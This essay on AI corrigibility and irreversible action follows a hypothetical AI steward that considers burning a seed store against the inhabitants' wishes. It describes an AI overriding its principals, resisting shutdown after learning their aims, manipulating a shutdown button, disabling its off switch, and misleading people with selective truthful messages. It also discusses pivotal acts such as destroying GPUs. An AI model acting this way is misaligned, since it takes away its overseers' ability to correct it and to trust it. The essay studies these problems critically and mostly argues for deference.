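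People don't generally reason this carefully. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. One experiment used a game that Baldava's *Unilateralist* describes in a computer version. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member has a private clue of known reliability about which box holds the prize. Across the experiments, people often forced an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They were more careful because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, but they still acted too often overall. This dislike reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A human in the steward's position might therefore hesitate,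 but an AI might not share that reluctance.

The steward can consult its own earlier reviews and the opinions of the inhabitants, who have no furnace, but it has no rivals whose silence it could interpret. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether a vote should include people who can't carry out the act themselves. Leaving them out can bias the result, since some may lack the means only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never prepared for it. If most of the inhabitants refused to build a furnace, their refusal is some evidence against the act.

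### The option that looks best

A steward planning for the long term would probably compare many policies and choose the one with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen policy is probably overrated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three policies are all truly worth 0, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking policy will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. With a hundred policies, the figure rises to about 2.5. A cleverer steward that thought of more options would overestimate its choice by more, unless its estimates also became more accurate.

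The problem shrinks when one option really is much better than the others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to some of their figures. If burning the store were far better than every alternative, it would probably rank first on its merits rather than because of a lucky error.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected before the analysis. If *s*² is the variance of the options' true values and *n*² the variance of the errors, the share of an estimate's surplus over that expectation that one should keep is

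*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *n*²)

When the true values and the errors have equal variance, half of the surplus remains. When the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, only a tenth remains. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's note on this work, describes the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one group and uses the group's spread to help judge how much of a high estimate is noise.

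Suppose the steward expected no difference between burning and keeping, then estimates that burning is 100 units better. If its errors are large enough to call for a 90% discount, it should claim an advantage of only 10. Burning would still come out ahead, so the optimizer's curse alone doesn't show that the steward is wrong. But an advantage of 10 may no longer outweigh the value of waiting to learn more. The steward also has to know how large its errors are, and it can't measure them for thousand-year forecasts until some of those forecasts have come due.

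### Effects too distant to weigh

The correction for the optimizer's curse assumes that the steward can roughly estimate the value of each option. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what happens when it can't. Someone deciding whether to act can't predict most of the act's consequences, and some philosophers, including James Lenman, have worried that this leaves people clueless about which acts have better consequences.

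Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. If the steward locks the vault five minutes late, a technician gets home late, and over centuries this may change who is born. The result could be wonderful or terrible, but there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Greaves argues that agents can treat such possibilities as cancelling out, so this simple cluelessness need not stop the steward from deciding when to lock up.

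In complex cases there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. People who lived among wild animals might come to care more about suffering, and their descendants might treat all animals better for ten thousand years. They might also get used to watching animals starve. Burning the store might spare billions of animals, or it might teach everyone that an AI may settle moral questions by force. These effects won't simply cancel out, because each has its own cause and could be much larger than the others. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If so, even the late locking of the vault is hard to judge.

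Cluelessness weakens the steward's case for burning the store more than it weakens the critics' case against it. The steward's argument rests almost entirely on distant effects, while the critics can point to things that would be true the next morning, such as the loss of the species and the fact that nobody agreed to it. Cluelessness doesn't show that keeping the store is better in the long run, however, because the long-run effects of keeping it are just as hard to predict.

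### If the steward really does know more

The strongest reply on the steward's behalf is that such caution suits agents whose judgement is about as good as their peers'. A doctor, for example, doesn't ask patients to vote on a diagnosis. If the steward has studied every ecosystem on record and the inhabitants have not, it could argue that deferring to them would mean knowingly choosing the worse answer, and that animals would suffer as a result.

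The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" compares its rules with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that one party normally has authority over another if the other would do better at acting on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues use the comparison to support deferring to rules and groups, but a steward with much better judgement than the inhabitants could use the same test to argue that they should defer to it.

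When voters judge independently and both answers start out equally likely, the ideal weight for each vote is the logarithm of *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability that the voter is right. A steward that is right 95 per cent of the time then counts for about as much as fifteen inhabitants who are each right 55 per cent of the time. If fifteen more inhabitants opposed the fire than supported it, their judgement should outweigh the steward's. A steward that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would count for about thirty-four such inhabitants.

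These figures overstate how reliable the inhabitants are, because real people don't judge independently. If ten thousand of them hold a view because they went to the same schools, their agreement may deserve little more weight than one teacher's opinion. And if each person is right less than half the time, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. So an expert can be justified in overruling a crowd on a question of fact.

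The steward still has to show that it is such an expert on this question. It may have an excellent record of forecasting harvests and floods, where it can check its forecasts within a year. That record is much weaker evidence that it can predict how its world will treat animals a thousand years from now. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence could not fully predict how people will settle into new ways of living together, partly because each new technology changes the society it enters. The steward's forecast about later deciders depends on this kind of prediction.

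The paper also argues that imposing a solution on people would be illegitimate even if the prediction were right. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject that claim, and evidence about how accurately the steward predicts could not settle the dispute.

The steward can test how much of the disagreement comes from its superior knowledge by publishing the facts about how wild animals live and die and seeing whether the inhabitants change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that experts who hold a secret too dangerous to share could imagine how other people would vote if they knew it, but the steward does not have to imagine this because its facts are safe to publish. If the inhabitants change their minds, the steward no longer needs to act alone. If they understand the facts and still object, its greater knowledge no longer explains the disagreement.

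## Could an irreversible act by an AI ever be right?

The smallpox vaccination campaign set out to end the disease permanently and succeeded, and few people regret the result. Doubts about the steward's judgement are therefore not enough to rule out every irreversible act, and some people have argued that an AI may one day have to carry one out.

### The animals that would be born

The steward's objection to release comes from a real debate over whether people should send life to other planets. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) sets out the case in favour. Earth will remain habitable for perhaps 1 to 3.5 billion years, but some small red stars will shine for trillions. A probe carrying microbes might start life on a planet near one of them. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, sending one could do an enormous amount of good.

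*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a philosophy paper, considers the animals that might eventually evolve there. Its argument against creating them has three premises:

- Most sentient wild animals die before adulthood, often from hunger, thirst, disease or injury.
- Wild ecosystems on another world would probably involve suffering comparable to that on Earth.
- Nobody should expose new beings to a serious risk of such suffering without a strong justification.

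The first premise is based on how animals breed. Sivula notes that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. In a stable population, only about two of each pair's offspring live to replace their parents. Many of the others die before they can feel anything, so judging the suffering by the number of eggs would overestimate it.

For the second premise, the paper points out that people would have to build the new ecosystems from Earth's organisms. It also argues that natural selection favours pain because it is a simple and efficient way to steer an animal away from injury. Missing a reward may frustrate an animal, while avoiding a punishment gives it little pleasure. This may explain why suffering is common, but it doesn't show how that suffering compares with the pleasures of the same lives.

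The paper then rejects three arguments for creating such life. One, the "logger argument", is that anyone who objects to creating new wild animals must also want to kill the existing ones, which is absurd. The paper replies that it is wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, but that this is no reason to kill orphans. Existing animals generally try to avoid death, and exterminating them might also corrupt the values of whoever did it.

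Another argument is that wild animals feel more pleasure than suffering overall. The paper considers it too permissive to judge a world by whether its pleasure exceeds its suffering. It mentions Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city where most people's happiness depends on the constant misery of one child. Many readers think nobody should create such a city, even though its pleasures exceed its pains. The test is also vague, because people disagree about whether any amount of pleasure can make up for burning alive. The paper also finds the evidence that wild animals feel more pleasure than suffering too weak to rely on.

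The last argument appeals to something other than how the animals feel, such as the value of an ecosystem or the meaning of an animal's life. The paper argues that it is presumptuous to decide on an animal's behalf that it should live, and suffer, for such a reason. People who value ecosystems for their own sake will not find this decisive, since they think welfare is only one of the things that matter. The paper also leaves open whether benefits to humanity could justify spreading life.

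Its case is fairly robust because it does not depend on suffering outweighing pleasure in nature. Someone who thinks the average wild animal has a good life could still accept it if they believe the worst lives are too bad to create for the sake of the others.

If the steward accepts all this, it has a good reason not to release the life. But the paper adds that people who spread life to another world could hardly undo it, while people who hold back can change their minds later, so the case for spreading life would have to be "rock-solid". The same reasoning counts against burning the store, which would also stop people from changing their minds. Sivula takes the risk of suffering seriously and concludes that humanity should abstain until research shows whether suffering prevails in nature and whether people could spread life without it. The writer Brian Tomasik, who made an earlier version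 of the argument, asks whether future people should pause and look for more compassionate alternatives. A steward could follow any of this advice by leaving the vault locked.

The steward has a good answer to this: frozen embryos feel nothing, so burning them would not kill any creature that wants to live, and the reply to the logger argument doesn't apply to them. But to justify burning the embryos rather than just not releasing them, the steward still has to rely on its forecast that somebody else will release them. Even then, the argument applies mainly to the animal samples. Wheat can't suffer, so concern for animals gives the steward little reason to burn the seeds.

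### When waiting is final too

The case for delay assumes that the choice will still exist later. Sivula warns that if humanity waits to send life to the stars because Earth has a billion years left, a catastrophe could leave nobody to send it. He cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity will not survive the next century. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would have only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, so planning to decide in a thousand years would probably mean never acting.

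Nesvold writes in *The Thorny Ethics of Planetary Engineering* that people who gave Mars an Earth-like climate might exterminate native microbes without ever detecting them. She warns that by the time people agree on the ethics of such projects, it may be too late. The danger here is that someone will act while everyone else is still discussing the question.

These two deadlines have opposite implications for the seed store. If the samples are dying, there is more reason to regrow them or release the life sooner, because burning them only brings the loss forward. Suppose release has a 60 per cent chance of being good, with a benefit of 100 if it is and a harm of 100 if it isn't. Releasing the life now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. If the inhabitants could find out for certain by waiting, and storage cost 5, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 5, or 55. But if the samples had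 only a 40 per cent chance of surviving until then, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 60 − 5, or 19, which is slightly less than releasing the life immediately.

Time pressure can favour burning the store only if someone is likely to misuse it. Take the earlier example, in which release has a 40 per cent chance of being good and well-informed later deciders make keeping the store worth 35. Now suppose that raiders may seize the vault before anyone has learned more, and would release everything. A release without further knowledge is worth −20 on average. If *r* is the chance that the raiders come first, keeping the store is worth

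(1 − *r*) × 40 − *r* × 20 − 5 = 35 − 60*r*

This falls below zero, the value of burning the store, when *r* is above about 58 per cent. But suppose the steward could also move the store to a safer place, which would cut the risk from raiders by nine tenths but take 10 off the total value. Moving it would be worth 25 − 6*r*.

| Chance that raiders come first | Keep the store where it is | Move the store | Burn the store |
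|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| 20% | 23 | 23.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| 80% | −13 | 20.2 | 0 |

At 80 per cent, a steward that compared only keeping and burning would burn the store and lose the 20 units it could have had by moving the store. If there were nowhere to move the store, burning would be the best choice left.

The steward's case is stronger if a bad release would do ten times as much harm. Burning the store would then be better than keeping it in place once the risk from raiders passed about 6 per cent, and better than moving it once the risk passed about 42 per cent. Destruction can therefore be justified even when a safer place exists, if misuse is likely enough and would do enough harm.

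The danger may be ongoing, with no known date. With the original figures, if the chance of a raid were 1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would reach the 58 per cent limit after about 87 years. A steady risk like this, or the risk of smallpox escaping from the stocks, limits how long people can sensibly spend deciding, but it doesn't require them to decide immediately.

### The debate over the pivotal act

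The best-known argument for a drastic step under time pressure is about AI itself. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that AI alignment researchers once used "pivotal" for disasters as well as successes. They now use "pivotal act" for a good event that secures a win or makes one much more likely. The win is usually that nobody builds an AI that destroys the world.

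Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His argument starts from a time limit. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world with AGI, five other groups will be able to as well. If the powerful groups all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

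A group that builds a weak and safe AI hasn't solved the problem, because somebody else can still build a dangerous one six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to do something powerful enough to stop the rest. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the real act would need to be.

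He doesn't think such an act would be safe. An AI able to destroy every GPU could also kill everyone, and its makers would have to get it right on the first attempt that mattered. He would still accept an AGI that completed the task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain extinction. Someone who put the danger from other AI projects at 1 per cent would have no reason to accept a risk anywhere near that high.

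In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues against planning for a pivotal act. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will cause it. But he denies that the first group with safe AGI should therefore shut the others down by force. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

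Critch also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that meant to sabotage its competitors would need staff who accepted a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with the company, and as the team grew its members would start to distrust one another. If they ever got a powerful tool, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors who heard of the plan would fear for their safety and take more risks to finish first. A reader replied in the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that it is not enough to show that such plans cause problems, because the overall effect of aiming for the act is what matters. That is a fair point, but supporters of a pivotal act then have to include these harms when they judge the overall effect.

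Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet, and he does not object in principle to destroying hardware. But he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to do it. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a scenario in which several states and companies each build part of a network that would shut down rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that any act strong enough to stop other projects is too powerful to be safe, and takes this as a reason why no single actor should attempt one.

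Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked how the network's operators would monitor every computer, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether anyone could be sure the operators would stay friendly to their citizens. Another reader worried that a false alarm might make the system fire into a foreign country. These questions apply to any worldwide enforcement, however many governments share it. Sharing it makes one actor's error less likely to decide everything, but could still produce an oppressive system that is hard to remove.

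Some later critics question whether anyone will face this choice. A commenter on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* attributes the idea of a pivotal act to the belief that AI will be able to carry one out long before anyone can trust it to keep improving itself. If that gap is short, the leading group might be able to rely on trustworthy AI instead. The commenter also expects that a large civilisation with advanced AI would discover any world-destroying technology before a small group did, and could then ban it. A contributor to *Pivotal acts means something specific* complains that the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

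Yudkowsky has since campaigned for a ban by treaty. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he told the New York Times he would call his book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty that shut AI down. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary*, is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

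In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal that combines legal prohibitions on dangerous research with several kinds of verification. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today but could become less effective as AI advances. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

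The treaty is closer to what Critch wanted, since many governments would have to agree to it openly. It is also less final than a pivotal act, because governments could lift the ban if researchers learned to build such AI safely. But if governments never agree, Yudkowsky's original problem remains, and the time limit gets closer while they negotiate.

The pivotal-act debate gives the steward little support. Yudkowsky's time limit comes from rivals, and the steward has no rivals. Burning every GPU would also be less final than burning the seed store, because people who still had the designs could make more chips.

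### Tying one's own hands

A defender of the steward might point out that people often limit their own future choices, sometimes wisely. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering the ship towards them. On this view, burning the store would protect the inhabitants from a temptation that the steward can foresee and they can't.

But Ulysses chose the ropes for himself, and his crew untied him once the ship was out of danger. A promise is also easier to undo than a fire, because the person who received it can release the person who made it. The steward would be binding other people, and nobody could release them.

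Constitutions are a better comparison, since they bind people who weren't alive to agree to them. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses a standard example of self-binding, but later stressed that the people who write constitutions often mean to bind others. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next, and suggested that laws should expire after nineteen years. Most countries make their constitutions hard but not impossible to change. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy, but it also allows the German people to replace the whole document.

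The inhabitants could protect the store in the same way, for example with a law that forbids release unless nine tenths of them vote for it in two elections ten years apart. This would hold back a careless majority, and the samples would still be there if the inhabitants later had good reason to use them. A constitutional rule can also defend people's ability to choose, as a ban on abolishing elections does, whereas burning the store protects no such ability.

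Sometimes a government binds its successors by destroying something, with good results. South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and dismantled them around 1990, a few years before its first democratic election. International inspectors later verified this. Some observers suspect that the government wanted to keep the bombs from its successors, a motive close to the steward's. However, South Africa kept its enriched uranium, so a later government could have built new bombs at a cost, whereas the steward's fire would leave the inhabitants nothing to rebuild from.

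### What a justified act would need

The arguments for acting irreversibly are strongest when four conditions hold together. The seed-store case, as described at the start, fails all of them.

| Condition | What would satisfy it | The seed-store case |
|---|---|---|
| A real deadline | A serious harm is likely before anyone can learn more, and the act would prevent it | Fails: the store is in good order and the decision can wait until next year |
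| No less final alternative | Sealing, moving, copying or destroying only part would not be enough | Fails: the steward can keep the vault shut |
| Evidence that others can check | People other than the agent can test the danger and the claim that nothing milder would work | Fails: nobody has tested the forecast about later deciders |
| Authority to decide | The people affected, or an institution they accept, have given the agent this decision | Fails: the inhabitants have not agreed |

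The right alternative depends on the threat. Copies protect against decay and accidents, but if the danger is that raiders will release the seeds recklessly, each copy gives them another target. A stronger lock would help keep raiders out, but it wouldn't keep the seeds alive. A steward that rejects one alternative therefore hasn't shown that the others would fail. It also can't justify acting by pointing to an emergency it created, for instance by letting the freezers break down and then claiming it has to act before the seeds die.

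The third condition matters because an agent that already wants to act can easily persuade itself that time is short. Critch's proposal to show outsiders what an AI can do is one way to meet this condition. The steward would have to publish both the facts about wild animals and its reasons for expecting a bad release. The reasons would be harder to check than the facts, but people could at least dispute them.

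The steward does not gain the authority to burn the store by being right, or by running the world's water supply and hospitals well. Developers currently give AI systems much less freedom than such an act would require. In *Claude's new constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". That wording allows for AI systems to have more authority later, but an AI that followed it today could not burn the store against the inhabitants' wishes. Even a vote by the inhabitants would not give the steward full authority, because burning the store would also limit the choices of people not yet born.

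A steward that kept to these conditions would let a disaster happen if it alone could see the disaster coming and could neither prove it nor get permission in time. Yudkowsky's argument is troubling partly because he thinks humanity may face a situation like this. But if the steward may ignore the conditions whenever it feels sure enough, they will not stop a steward that is confident and wrong, which is the main danger they are meant to guard against. The inhabitants can reduce the risk of an avoidable disaster by agreeing in advance on what the steward may do in an emergency.

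Suppose one sealed tray in the store holds a virus that would kill most of the inhabitants. Years ago they voted that the steward should incinerate the tray if it was ever about to break open, and they gave their own engineers access to the store's sensors. The building is now flooding. The engineers can see that the tray will give way within the hour, and they confirm that nobody can reach it or move it. The steward burns the tray and leaves everything else in the store alone. It was right to do so, even though the virus can never be recovered.

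## What does human correction add, and when does it come too late?

Before the steward burned the leaking tray, the engineers confirmed that nobody could move it. If they had known of a way, they could have told the steward to stop. An AI that asks before it acts may learn that it is wrong, and a simple game shows how much asking is worth.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

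Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. A human who always knows which case it is would allow the good act and stop the bad one, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The robot gains 5 by asking, even though its plan was probably fine.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot gains by asking a perfect judge whenever it thinks an act could be either good or bad. This gain is a quasi-option value, because the human's answer supplies what the inhabitants would otherwise learn by waiting. The human must choose for a reason, since a switch that went off at random would give the robot no information and so no reason to wait.

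Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with chance ε in either case, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 50 = 9 − 14ε

This is more than 4 when ε is below about 0.36. At higher values of ε, the robot does better by ignoring the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

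The more certain the AI is, the better the human's judgment has to be for correction to help. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −50, and only the chance of harm changes.

| Chance that the act is harmful | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Asking is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 36% of the time |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% of the time |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% of the time |
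| 0 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

An AI that is sure of its estimate gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, and loses by asking one who makes mistakes. This is a problem because the AI may be wrong to be so sure. The problem is partly offset because even a confident AI has reason to ask before an act that could do enormous harm. If the act has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful but the harm is 500 instead of 50, asking is better as long as the human errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

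People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows the act with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the true worth of the act and a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human allows the good act in the example 73 per cent of the time and the bad one less than 1 per cent of the time, so asking is worth about 6.5. This is reassuring only if big mistakes are always easy to see, and the harm from burning or keeping a seed store may be centuries away, so people could misjudge it badly however large it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about beliefs and errors, and shows that in the general case the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

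Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI with too little confidence in its estimates is safe but ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

A human who knows less than the AI may also block good acts. Suppose the AI estimates a 10 per cent chance of harm using evidence the human hasn't seen, and the human estimates 20 per cent. The human expects the act to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, and refuses. Asking is then worth 0, while acting without permission is worth 4 by the AI's estimate. It usually helps if the AI shares its evidence, but Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that giving the human more information can make an AI less willing to wait, because the human also learns something from the AI's decision to ask.

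### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The robot in the game can learn what the human wants only from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit this is an important limitation. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose the steward thinks the inhabitants have one of three aims, and no single policy serves all three well. A compromise policy would be worth 50. If the inhabitants switched the steward off and pursued their real aim themselves, less skilfully than the steward could, the result would be worth 80. A steward with only these two choices would let them switch it off. But it could also watch the inhabitants until it learned their aim, then pursue that aim itself, for a result worth 100. It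 would prefer this to being switched off, and if it could foresee this, it would have a reason to resist shutdown today.

No harm follows if the steward learns the right aim. But if its way of learning is flawed, it will settle on a wrong aim just as confidently and resist the people who try to repair it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blogger's account of the dispute, describes the essay as MIRI's reply to the research group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. The post gives the example of an AI that is supposed to follow human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in our favourite colour. The AI might ask us which colour we prefer, because it is unsure, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

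The essay argues that building an AI that could never finish learning from people would also fail. If people's behaviour reveals what they want, the AI can learn it by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has little reason to think that people would do better than it would. And if some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI will average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal. The designers would need an AI that thinks its own reasoning may be wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, and in 2017 nobody knew how to specify one.

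The steward could run into this problem without being hostile to the inhabitants. It might question them about wild animals for a century, conclude that it had nothing more to learn, and light the fire. That would be reasonable in the off-switch game, where people contribute only information. But the inhabitants also complained that nobody had asked them. Even if the steward knew exactly what they thought, it would still need their consent, just as someone selling a house needs a co-owner's signature.

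### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible AI:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
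- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it changes itself or builds other AIs.

A corrigible AI lets people correct it even when its values are wrong, and even when it is convinced that those values are right. This differs from having good values, which lead an AI to do the right thing because it wants to. The steward means well but may still be incorrigible. If it cares only about preventing suffering and expects retraining to make it care less, it will see the retraining as a cause of suffering. Telling it that its designers had intended a different goal would not help, because it would judge that goal by its current one.

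Soares and colleagues also explain why uncertainty about values is not enough to make an AI accept correction. They imagine an AI programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would investigate, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the AI would still have a reason to look for forms of influence they don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

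Even a shutdown button is hard to design well. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for finishing its work. If it earns nothing for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it earns 20, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues examine a way to make the two outcomes equal. When people press the button, the AI receives the points it would have expected to earn if they hadn't.

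This can give the AI a reason to have its own button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Its expected score without a press is now 10, and it receives the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The arm therefore doubles the expected score the AI calculates for itself without changing the odds of heads.

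The AI would also be unwilling to accept even a tiny loss to make sure that machines it had programmed obeyed the shutdown button. A steward built this way might shut down at once when told to, while a furnace it had automated kept burning the seed store. Soares and colleagues knew of no method that met all their requirements, and called the problem wide open.

### Deference by design

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five separate scores that reward, in order of importance, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off options, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval or lying.

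Nayebi proves that when such an AI makes a single decision, its best policy is always to wait for approval. Its deference doesn't depend on being unsure what people want, so it would remain even after the AI had learned everything about them. The drawback is that it doesn't depend on the human's competence either, so an AI that followed this rule strictly would wait for permission to drive even if the human were a toddler.

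The proof covers AIs that have learned the five scores imperfectly, but the guarantee weakens quickly over many decisions. The bound on the chance of a violation multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round, where γ is how much the AI values the next round compared with the present one. If γ is 0.9, this factor is about 17 after ten rounds and about 340,000 after a hundred. The real risk may be much lower than the bound. But a steward that runs a world makes far more than a hundred decisions, so the theorem would guarantee very little unless the errors were tiny.

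Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible AI in every possible environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can. The proof doesn't rule out verifying a particular steward. Nayebi shows that checking an AI over a limited number of steps is feasible, though finding no violations in the next thousand steps wouldn't guarantee that there are none later.

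Perhaps the most important of these results for the steward's world is that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, meaning that an AI can have either without the other. Nayebi proves this with two small examples:

- An act is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. A corrigible AI proposes the act and waits, but its overseer approves everything, so people end up with −2.
- An act is worth slightly more than 0. An AI disables its off switch and carries out the act without asking. People benefit, although they could not have stopped it.

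Nayebi needs two further assumptions to show that corrigibility leads to benefit in a single decision. The overseer must always stop an act that they expect to be worse than shutting down, and shutting down must not itself be harmful on average. The overseer's judgement therefore matters as much as the AI's obedience. A steward that waited for permission would not protect the inhabitants if they approved its requests without reading them.

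Honesty doesn't fully protect the inhabitants either. Nayebi points out that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. The score for avoiding irreversible effects limits what the AI may do, but the AI still picks whichever permitted truthful message should lead to the best result for its task. A steward that wanted the store gone might show the inhabitants a hundred accurate films of starving fawns and none of healthy ones.

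### Before the fire and after it

When people switch off an AI, they correct the AI but don't undo what it has already done. This is often enough. If the steward has set a bad water price, for example, the inhabitants can retrain it and refund the money. But retraining it after it has burned the seed store won't bring back the seeds. At most, it might stop the steward from doing something similar elsewhere.

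In the example from the off-switch game, asking first is worth much less if people can undo most of the harm. Suppose they could later undo nine tenths of it, leaving a loss of 5 instead of 50. Acting at once would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, and asking a perfect judge would still be worth 9. Asking gains only 0.5, so it isn't worthwhile if the delay would lose more than that. When people can undo nothing, asking gains 5. A sensible steward would therefore fix most leaking pipes without asking, but would ask before acts like burning the store.

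People can prevent an irreversible act only if they are told about it beforehand. They need to hear the whole plan, because an AI can make a loss inevitable through steps that each look harmless. The steward might ask permission to retire a spare freezer, then to move a technician to another job, then to stop testing the seeds. Nayebi models this kind of gradual loss with a meter that rises a little with each risky action until people have lost control. If the inhabitants hear only about the final step, it may be too late to save the seeds.

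Reviewers also need time. If the steward's argument contains a mistake and they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it on each day they study it, their chance of finding it is 40 per cent within ten days, 79 per cent within thirty and 99 per cent within ninety. Since the store is in good order, waiting ninety days would do almost no harm. The steward should also treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise, it could burn the store after sending its request to the wrong office.

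Reviewers have to be able to understand the steward's reasons, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can hold officials to account only if they can follow the reasons for a decision, or at least judge the officials' record. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six standards, including accountability and whether people can correct it, and finds that it structurally fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two, which concern reasons that nobody can follow and a permanent gap in ability, would need new political theory. Rost also warns that safeguards that normally work independently could fail together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee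 the ruler.

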